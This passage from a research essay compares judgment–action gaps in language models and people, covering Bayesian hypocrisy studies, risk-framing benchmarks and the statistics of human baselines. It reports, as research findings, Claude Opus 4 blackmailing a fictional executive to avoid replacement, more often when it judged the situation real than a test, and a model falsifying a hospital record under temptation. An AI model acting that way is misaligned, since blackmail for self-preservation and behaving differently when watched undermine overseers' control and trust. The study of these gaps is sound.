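In a later experiment, the same people both did the reasoning and judged it. They were told that a man and a woman worked for an airline, one as a pilot and one as a flight attendant, and estimated who was the pilot. They revised their estimates after learning that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. Their answers took into account that most pilots are men, and came close to what Bayes' rule requires. After some unrelated trivia questions, they rated Person X's claim about the surgeons and again disapproved. Cao and colleagues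 called this Bayesian hypocrisy.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, reanalysed the human data and gave the same tasks to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows median ratings of how fair, just, accurate and intelligent Person X's claim was, where 4 is neutral.

| Source | Number of people or sessions | Median rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
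| People | 348 | 3 to 4, depending on the quality |
| GPT-4o | 840 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 840 | 1 |

Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models show the same hypocrisy as people, but to a greater degree. The models were certainly harsher, but whether they were more hypocritical depends on what their own estimates implied about Person X.

Let *p* be the chance that someone is the doctor before any mention of surgery, *d* the share of doctors who perform surgery and *n* the share of nurses who do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a person who has performed surgery is the doctor is

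*pd* ÷ [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*n*].

Suppose *p* is 70% for the man and 30% for the woman, and half of doctors and 1% of nurses operate. The chance of being a doctor is then 99% for the man and 96% for the woman, so Person X is right by a small margin. If no nurse operates, *n* is zero and the chance is 100% for both, so Person X is wrong.

The models put *n* at exactly zero in at least 99% of the sessions that asked about nurses. By their own estimates, Person X's claim was inaccurate, and rating it low for accuracy was consistent with Bayes' rule. People tended to accept that some nurses take part in surgery, so the charge of inconsistency applies better to them. The models may still have been somewhat inconsistent, because their final probabilities were often below the 100% that their other answers implied. But their harsher ratings don't show that the models were more hypocritical than people.

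People were less critical when the claim concerned butchers, firefighters or construction workers instead of doctors, whereas the models condemned it in every case, and this may be the more telling difference. The models also differed from each other in how they shared imaginary money with Person X. Claude gave nothing to a Person X who favored the man and 15 cents to one who called the two equally likely. GPT-4o gave 14 cents and 15 cents, so its criticism of Person X had almost no effect on how it divided the money. People, who were sharing real money, gave significantly less to the Person X they disapproved of.

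### Hypothetical and real-world framings

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) included the newest models in any of these comparisons, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested whether models treat an abstract gamble the same way as a gamble in a realistic situation. The second Cambridge study similarly compared short and detailed versions of the shock task, but Mikaelson and colleagues studied attitudes to risk and didn't ask what was right.

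In the abstract version, a model chose between a guaranteed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a model that gives it up for much less is cautious. The realistic versions involved choices about things such as a teachers' pension fund or an experimental crop. Most models still chose whichever option was worth more on average. Claude Opus 5 became strongly cautious in six of the 13 situations that the researchers plotted, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so only for the pension fund.

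Opus 5 was most cautious about its own independence. It could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. In the answer the researchers reproduce, it chose 14, saying that greater independence wasn't something to maximize. Someone who had seen only the abstract gamble would have predicted the opposite choice. But the realistic version gave the model new reasons to be careful, so the change doesn't show that Opus 5 had misstated its preferences.

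The researchers also told models that their tokens would determine something of value, such as extra computing power for the model or money for a person. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, and in 18 of those the model became more cautious. People also become more cautious as the stakes rise, especially when the money is real. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to any of these consequences.

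Some of Opus 5's changes are hard to separate from its sensitivity to wording. Its switching point moved by 1.20 tokens when the gamble was for a person's money instead of its own worthless tokens, but it moved by 1.46 tokens when the researchers only changed whether the choices appeared together or one at a time. The switching points of the other frontier models they checked this way hardly moved.

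Mikaelson and colleagues take no position on whether a model treats any of these choices as real. In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, a model could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test.

Reblitz-Richardson tested the effect of framing by telling OLMo-3 that the scenarios were an internal safety evaluation. This lowered the gap without temptation by about 0.01 and had no detectable effect on how much temptation added to the gap (−0.008, interval −0.026 to 0.012). OLMo-3 is a small model and answered with a single letter, so the notice may have had little chance to influence it. The result is weak evidence about larger models that reason at length about whether they are being tested.

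## How large a model's gap must be to fall outside the human range

We can't tell whether OLMo-3 falsifies Dana's hospital record more readily than a clerk with the same opinion of falsifying records until researchers ask people and language models both to judge and to act in the same scenarios. Some arithmetic beforehand can give us a good idea of how large that study would have to be.

### Comparing a model's gap with people's

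Suppose people and a model answer questions about the same scenarios. Some questions ask for a choice and others for a third-person judgment. Let *V* be the share of choices that go to the violating option, and *R* the share of judgments that call that option right. The gap is

*G* = *V* − *R*,

and the model differs from people by

*D* = *G*(model) − *G*(people).

The figures in this example are invented.

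| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the violation (*V*) | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Judged the violation right (*R*) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gap (*G*) | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The model breaks the rule more often than people do and approves of breaking it less often. Both differences count towards *D*, which is 0.20.

Because *G* is a level gap, researchers should also report the contradiction rate. The 0.19 that Reblitz-Richardson found for OLMo-3, and the 0.10 that remained without the temptation, are contradiction rates, so they can't be used as values of *G* in the formula.

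Before collecting data, the researchers fix a margin *m*, the largest difference they would still consider unimportant. Afterwards they calculate a 95% interval for *D*. The model's gap is unlike people's if the whole interval lies above *m* or below −*m*. It is humanlike if the whole interval lies between −*m* and *m*. Otherwise the question stays undecided.

| Interval for *D*, with *m* = 0.10 | Verdict |
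|---|---|
| 0.13 to 0.27 | Unlike people, with a larger gap |
| −0.24 to −0.12 | Unlike people, with a smaller gap |
| 0.02 to 0.08 | Humanlike, although the difference is statistically significant |
| 0.02 to 0.18 | Undecided, although the difference is statistically significant |
| −0.15 to 0.12 | Undecided, with no difference detected |

Medical researchers use rules of this kind to show that a new treatment is about as good as an old one. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets out a version for comparing two methods, in which "no difference detected" never counts as evidence that they are equivalent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, explains that a non-significant result is expected both when the methods are equivalent and when the study was too small to tell them apart.

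The opposite mistake is to treat any statistically significant difference as an important one. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, illustrates this with an imaginary school district that tests a reading app. The district decides in advance that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations wouldn't matter. The trial finds a significant gain (p = 0.034), but the interval around it runs from 0.02 to 0.58, so the true gain could be trivial or large.

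The standard equivalence test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval (see the review), but the interval in the engineers' guide is 95%. Using 95% for every verdict is simpler and makes it slightly harder to call a model humanlike.

The margin has to be set first because it can determine the verdict. If the interval is 0.13 to 0.27, the model counts as unlike people with a margin of 0.10 and as humanlike with a margin of 0.30, while a margin of 0.15 leaves the matter undecided. There is no correct value. A hospital might base the margin on how many extra false records it could tolerate. A psychologist might base it on how much people's own *G* changes when the scenarios are reworded, since a difference smaller than that would hardly make the model unusual.

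### How many answers the comparison needs

The calculation of *D* uses four sets of answers, or cells: people's choices, people's judgments, the model's choices and the model's judgments. Each cell yields a proportion *p*, and with *n* independent answers the squared standard error of a proportion is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. This is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25/*n*. Adding up the four cells gives

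standard error of *D* ≤ √(4 × 0.25/*n*) = 1/√*n*.

With 800 answers in each cell, the standard error is at most 0.035. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so a *D* of 0.20 has an interval of 0.13 to 0.27 and the invented model's gap counts as unlike people's. (With the actual proportions in the example, the interval narrows to 0.15 to 0.25.)

Researchers planning a study also want a good chance of noticing a difference that exists. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for this. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the estimate has to lie 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. In the four-cell comparison, this requires

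*n* = (2.8/δ)².

| Difference to detect | Answers needed in each cell |
|---|---|
| 58 points | 23 |
| 20 points | 196 |
| 10 points | 784 |
| 5 points | 3,136 |

The first row uses 23 because that is the average size of the two groups in the first Cambridge comparison, which were large enough to reveal the very large gap in money kept. A study of models and people with groups of 23 would miss most differences smaller than 58 points, so finding no difference would be little evidence that none exists.

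These numbers are for distinguishing *D* from zero. Distinguishing it from the margin is harder when the two are close. With a margin of 0.10, a true *D* of 0.20 is 10 points away and requires 784 answers per cell, while a true *D* of 0.12 is only 2 points away and requires 19,600. Showing that a model is humanlike takes about 1,050 answers per cell even if it doesn't differ from people at all, because the whole interval has to fall between the two ends of the margin. If a model's gap is moderately larger than people's, any study of ordinary size should be expected to return a verdict of "undecided".

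### Why repeated runs aren't extra people

A researcher can get 800 answers from a language model in minutes by repeating the same questions. The formula assumes independent answers, but these aren't independent in the way that answers from 800 people would be. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that although fresh runs of one prompt may be independent draws from that model's possible outputs, they all come from the same network with the same training. Treating them as separate participants exaggerates the sample size and makes the interval too narrow.

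Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares asking a few models many questions to a reading experiment. If one participant reads 40 sentences, treating the 40 observations as if they came from 40 people is a mistake called pseudoreplication. When only a few models are tested, Lin recommends limiting conclusions to those models and generalising over the questions instead, provided the questions are a fair sample of those that researchers could have asked.

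This is why the errors have to be grouped by scenario. Asking OLMo-3 about Dana another thousand times would show precisely how often it falsifies Dana's record, but not what it does when an accountant is missing a receipt. Grouping the errors means calculating *D* separately for each scenario and then measuring how much it varies across scenarios.

Suppose the true difference between the model and people averages 0.20 but varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.24. The table shows roughly what a researcher would find with 800 answers per cell, divided in two ways.

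| Scenarios | Answers per cell in each scenario | 95% interval for *D* | Verdict with *m* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | 0.08 to 0.32 | Undecided |
| 100 | 8 | 0.12 to 0.28 | Unlike people |

Extra runs help a little because they reduce the noise within each scenario. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. (The example's assumptions give 12.9 and 6.8 instead.) Even with unlimited runs, this difference would still be around 6 points, and only more questions can reduce it further.

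The calculated standard error can also be too small if it ignores similarities between scenarios. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 once the calculation took the shared passages into account. A set of 100 scenarios has the same problem if 20 of them are variations on a hospital clerk. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, warns that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

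Software can also make runs dependent in less obvious ways. Reblitz-Richardson discovered after publication that some of the sampled runs had shared a sequence of random numbers, so the first run of every scenario used the same numbers, the second run of every scenario shared another set, and so on. Allowing for this widened the affected intervals by 10% to 48%. The lower limit for the excess contradiction rate due to the temptation fell from 0.02 to zero, which is why the evidence for an effect of temptation on that measure is so marginal.

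The usual formula for a confidence interval may not work when a study has few scenarios. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that the standard correction for grouped questions doesn't fix the problem. A study with 25 scenarios would do better to use a Bayesian model that represents the grouping directly.

### The human half of the comparison

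People's answers come in groups too, since each person usually answers several questions. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), 25 people each made ten choices about which of two people was morally better. To avoid treating the 250 choices as independent, the researchers recalculated the result 100,000 times, each time drawing participants at random with all ten of their answers. For one of the two kinds of comparison, the resulting interval for people's agreement with the models included 50%, so the data didn't rule out an even split.

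*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) had 132 people answer 20 of the scenarios it gave to models. For the direct comparison, it pooled their answers into a single "survey respondent" and measured it the same way as each model. It also fitted a statistical model with separate terms for each person's tendency to break rules and each scenario's difficulty. This is useful because pooling alone hides whether people differ from one another or each person's choices vary. If people break a rule 30% of the time, it may be that 30% of them always break it, whereas a model that breaks it in 30% of runs may have a 30% chance of doing so each time.

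A reporting standard from outside moral psychology already covers much of what a reader would need to know about such a baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. Developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited, as well as the test conditions and any differences between the human test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why. Few of the comparisons between people and models on moral questions would meet all of these requirements.

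*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* tried to validate its models' predictions of whether people report crimes by hiring four annotators to judge whether the crimes in 80 of the scenarios *should* be reported. These third-person judgments can't confirm a prediction about what people do.

A scenario may also measure different things in people and in models. Psychologists call measuring the same thing in both groups measurement invariance, and Lin regards direct comparisons of average scores as uninterpretable without it. The requirement applies most clearly to a questionnaire that sums many answers into a score for a trait such as honesty. *G* doesn't need the same proof because it is only a difference between two observed rates. But that difference isn't enough to show that a model is "more hypocritical" than people, which is a claim about a trait. Lin gives an example of how fragile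 such claims can be. GPT-4's accuracy on a test of false beliefs fell from 97.5% to zero when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it.

### The range of human gaps

Comparing a model's gap with published human gaps would be much cheaper than collecting new human data. The table lists some of the human results. A plus sign means people behaved worse than their words, and a minus sign means they behaved better. The trolley-style dilemmas have no sign because it is debatable which choice is better.

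| Comparison | Responses compared | Unit | Sign | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks for money, short text against the real task | Hypothetical and real choice | Points of the £20 | + | 55 |
| Shocks for money, same people and format | Hypothetical and real choice | Points of the £20 | + | 7 |
| Dictator game with £1 | Hypothetical and real choice | Points of the sum | None | About 0 |
| Dictator game with £5 | Hypothetical and real choice | Points of the sum | + | 10 |
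| Shocking one mouse to spare five | Hypothetical and real choice | Points of people | Unclear (acted more) | 18 |
| Taking one child's meal to save five, Chinese participants | Hypothetical and real choice | Points of people | Unclear (acted less) | 24 |
| Buying a charity daffodil | Self-forecast and conduct | Points of people | + | 40 |
| Objecting to prejudice against a Roma player | Imagined and real response | Points of people | + | 50 |
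| Cheating on sums | Self-forecast and conduct | Points of the sums | − | 26 |
| Professors' replies to students' emails | Self-report and record | Points of the emails | + | At least 34 |
| Taking the good job without calling it moral | Judgment and action | Share of people | + | At least 75% |
| Ignoring a lost coin flip, online | Judgment and action | Share of losers | + | 37% to 39% |

Someone could nearly always pick one row to argue that a model's gap is within the human range and another to argue that it is outside. Only the last two rows compare conduct with a moral standard, and neither comes from a task like Dana's. None of the rows gives a value of *G*.

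Gaps between hypothetical and real choices are common in people but not universal. Fitzgerald counts 36 studies in an older review that compared real stakes with hypothetical ones. In 26 of them, hypothetical stakes changed the typical answer to at least one question.

Comparing only tasks of one kind makes the units match, but the results still vary. In five dictator games, the share of the money that people gave away was 10.6, 6.7, 0, 9.7 and 9.3 percentage points higher when the money was imaginary, an average of 7.3. The confidence interval around that average shows how precisely we know the average, but we want to know how large the gap might be in the next experiment.

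Statisticians use a prediction interval to estimate the range of effects across studies. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that a 95% prediction interval should contain the true effect in a similar new study 95% of the time. It is wider than a confidence interval because it includes the real differences between studies as well as the uncertainty about their average. A rough prediction interval for the five dictator games, weighted equally, runs from −6 to 20 points. A model that was 15 points more generous with imaginary money than with real money would be well within it, as would one that was slightly less generous.

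Five studies are very few for this calculation. Mátrai and colleagues show that with few studies, most prediction intervals cover nearly every possible study, but some cover far fewer than they should. The limits of −6 and 20 are therefore only rough.

A much larger experiment, *Competition and moral behavior*, confirms how much results can depend on the design. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to design their own online tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 of these designs. Some teams measured donations or generosity, and about half measured cheating or deception. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse (*d* = −0.086, 95% interval −0.144 to −0.027).

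The true effect varied a lot around that average, with a standard deviation of 0.169 between designs. This can't be because the designs attracted different sorts of people, since assignment was random, and the researchers also analysed all the data in the same way. Nor did the designs that other teams had rated as better give systematically different results. Combining the published figures gives a 95% prediction interval of

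−0.086 ± 2.02 × √(0.169² + 0.030²), or about −0.43 to 0.26.

So another team studying the same question with its own reasonable design might find that competition makes people behave clearly worse or somewhat better. In *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) suggest also reporting the share of comparable studies whose effects are expected to fall beyond some threshold. By that method, competition would improve behaviour in about 30% of comparable designs.

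Huber and colleagues didn't measure a gap between judgment and action, but there is no reason to think such gaps depend less on design than what they did measure, so size alone is a weak test. A model's gap would have to be extreme to fall outside the range people show across experiments, and a merely large gap is informative only when compared with people's gap in the same scenarios. Even then, a different set of scenarios might reverse the answer. It helps to look at what the gap consists of, especially whom it benefits and what makes it grow or shrink.

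### Whether the gap is self-serving

People who are hypocritical in Batson's sense depart from their standards in ways that benefit themselves. Inattention and odd wording can also produce a gap, but there is no reason to expect that gap to favour the option that benefits the chooser.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by adding a third version of Dana's scenario to the original and the one without the temptation. In the third version, the state would pay the bonus for accurate records, making honesty profitable. If self-interest causes the gap, the gap should be largest in the original and smallest in the third version. If the gap is the same in all three, something else is causing it, perhaps the format of the question.

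People would probably show the self-serving pattern, though not in every case. In most rows of the table where people could save money or effort, they behaved worse than they had said they would. But the students who had a chance to cheat on their sums behaved better than forecast. We therefore can't assume that human gaps are selfish, and the test has to include people's answers to the same three versions.

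For a model, it is less clear whose interest counts. The bonus goes to Dana's hospital and saves Dana's job, and the model gets neither. A gap in favour of Dana might mean the model is playing the part of a worried clerk. A gap in favour of whoever wrote the instructions would look more like obedience. A gap that appeared only when the model itself stood to be replaced would need a different explanation. Researchers can distinguish these cases by changing only the beneficiary.

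Reblitz-Richardson has a first result of this kind, on who gets hurt instead of who benefits. OLMo-3's contradiction rate was 0.22 in scenarios about completing a task, 0.14 for forbidden shortcuts, 0.21 for favouring one's own group and 0.22 when the violation harmed someone absent. The model showed no sign of holding back more when somebody else would suffer, as a person might be expected to. But the comparison had only 18 scenarios with an absent victim and could have detected only a difference of about 0.40 or more, so it doesn't establish that the model is indifferent to victims.

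### How the gap responds to conditions

Two gaps of the same size can have different causes, and changing the conditions is a good way to find out whether they do. The table lists four conditions for which there is some evidence about both people and models.

| Condition | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting well | Gave 42% of £1 but 31% of £5. Fewer accepted a binding coin flip when the dull job came with shocks. | In the dictator game, four of ten models were more or less generous than people depending on the sum. |
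| Detail | Kept far more imaginary money once they went through the whole shock task. | Nine of 12 chose differently in detailed game scenes than in a bare text. |
| Being watched | Used the coin more often when the other person would find out, but the good jobs went to the same people as before. | OLMo-3 hardly changed when told of a safety evaluation. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less in runs where it said it was in a test. |
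| Time to think | Excused themselves less under a mental load, but more when tired. | Reasoning about the stakes reduced violations in Llama-3.1 and, less strongly, in OLMo-3. |

The rows on cost are the most promising, because paying people is easy and economists have done it for decades. Polachek and colleagues found that only one of ten models steadily lowered its offers in the ultimatum game as the sum rose. The other nine models' offers either held steady or moved up and down. Most of the models also made lower offers when they had been given wealth beforehand, which people don't do. Comparing average offers alone could therefore miss a model that matches the human average but responds to money in a way that no group of people does.

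The rows on detail come from different tasks, so they don't show that people and models respond alike. FeldmanHall and colleagues' step-by-step approach would also work with a model, starting with a two-line summary of Dana's position and ending with a simulated inbox that mentions the bonus only in passing. This would also test Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's claim that answers to brief descriptions don't generalise to agents.

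The effect of observation is harder to measure, because the runs in which Claude Opus 4 said that the situation was a test weren't assigned at random. Whatever made the model say so may also have made it behave better. In a fair comparison, researchers would tell the model in a random half of the runs that somebody will read the record. If a model then adopted a fairer-looking procedure but kept the unfair outcome, it would behave much as people did in Batson's experiments.

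Each of these tests checks whether a condition changes *G* by the same amount in people as in models. Fitzgerald distinguishes this kind of interaction from an average gap, and one can be large without the other. In a yogurt-buying experiment that Fitzgerald reanalysed, hypothetical stakes raised purchases by 18 points, but the effect of shopping in virtual reality differed by only 5 points between real and hypothetical stakes, which was within the margin of error.

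Testing an interaction requires eight cells instead of four, so detecting a 10-point difference takes up to 1,568 independent answers in each cell, twice as many as before. Testing four conditions also makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. Choosing one condition in advance would be better, and cost seems the best choice.

### Objections to a human standard

Comparisons with human temptation have a weakness, because the model gains nothing. A clerk who falsifies a record to keep a job has a motive we can understand, even if we condemn the lapse. OLMo-3 has no such motive, so even a small gap between its hypothetical and real choices may be stranger than a large one in people.

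This objection is largely right, but it is a reason to change the human comparison group, not to give up the comparison. The model reads about an imaginary bonus, so the closest human equivalent is an unpaid volunteer who reads the same page and answers as Dana, also with no job at stake. A second group could be tempted with real money. If the model's gap resembles the volunteers' gap, the lack of a reward doesn't make it odd, since people without a reward do the same. If it resembles only the paid group's gap, the objection is serious.

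A more basic objection is that human hypocrisy is a poor standard of conduct. If a quarter of clerks would falsify waiting times against their own judgment, a hospital that wants accurate records still has no reason to accept a system that does so just as often. The rule for *D* measures only resemblance to humans, so it can't determine what the hospital should accept. The hospital needs a separate limit on *V*, the rate of violations, and that limit can be far below the human rate.

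The two standards can even conflict. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, models usually said they would report a crime even when they predicted people would stay silent to protect a friend or relative. The researchers treat this as a lack of social sensitivity that could cause problems in real use. If people do act against their own judgment in such cases, the models' smaller gap would make *D* negative and might well fall outside the human range. But copying the human gap might not improve the models. The scenarios ranged from beatings that put someone in hospital to a shove in a hallway, and a model that thinks it right to report a sibling for a shove may have a questionable moral opinion. In that case, it would be better to correct the opinion than to have the model act against it.

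Scale is another reason for caution, because each clerk makes only a few such decisions a year, while copies of one model may make millions. With a margin of 0.10, a model could count as humanlike and still produce nearly 100,000 more violations than people would in every million tempting situations. The violations would also be distributed differently. If one clerk in five would falsify a record, most hospitals with a single clerk still have an honest one, but a model that reliably falsifies records in one kind of situation in five will do so in every hospital where that situation comes up, with no honest colleague there to notice.

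How widely a model is used affects the choice of margin and what to report beside it, but not whether the gap is humanlike. For a widely used model, the margin should be small, and the results should include the worst scenarios as well as the average. Scale also has an advantage, because a developer who finds the fault can correct every copy by retraining the model, which isn't possible with human clerks.

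The last difficulty is that models' training data probably includes descriptions of the experiments, since the trolley problem, the dictator game and Batson's coin are described all over the internet. A model might recognise the task and give the answer the literature presents as right, or the answer people typically gave. Either would make its gap a poor guide to what it does in a situation nobody has written about.

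*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a test in which researchers changed the meaning of 30 published moral scenarios by altering a few words, or even a single letter. In one scenario, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him". In another, a person who always paid off debts before buying things for themselves became one who paid off debts before buying food for their children. People's average rating of that person fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while the rating from a model of the GPT-4 family rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81.

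The model may have memorized the published scenario or given too little weight to the changed words. The ratings don't distinguish between these explanations, but either way, a researcher who tested only the original wording would have overestimated how closely the model's judgments followed people's. The model's answers also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.06 for the new wording against 2.34 among people, so repeating the question would have made the wrong answer look very certain.

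New scenarios reduce the problem, as long as both people and models answer them before they are published. This means the human baseline can't come from an old article, even for a task as well studied as Batson's. New scenarios would also make the human results more trustworthy, because participants have sometimes heard of the famous experiments.
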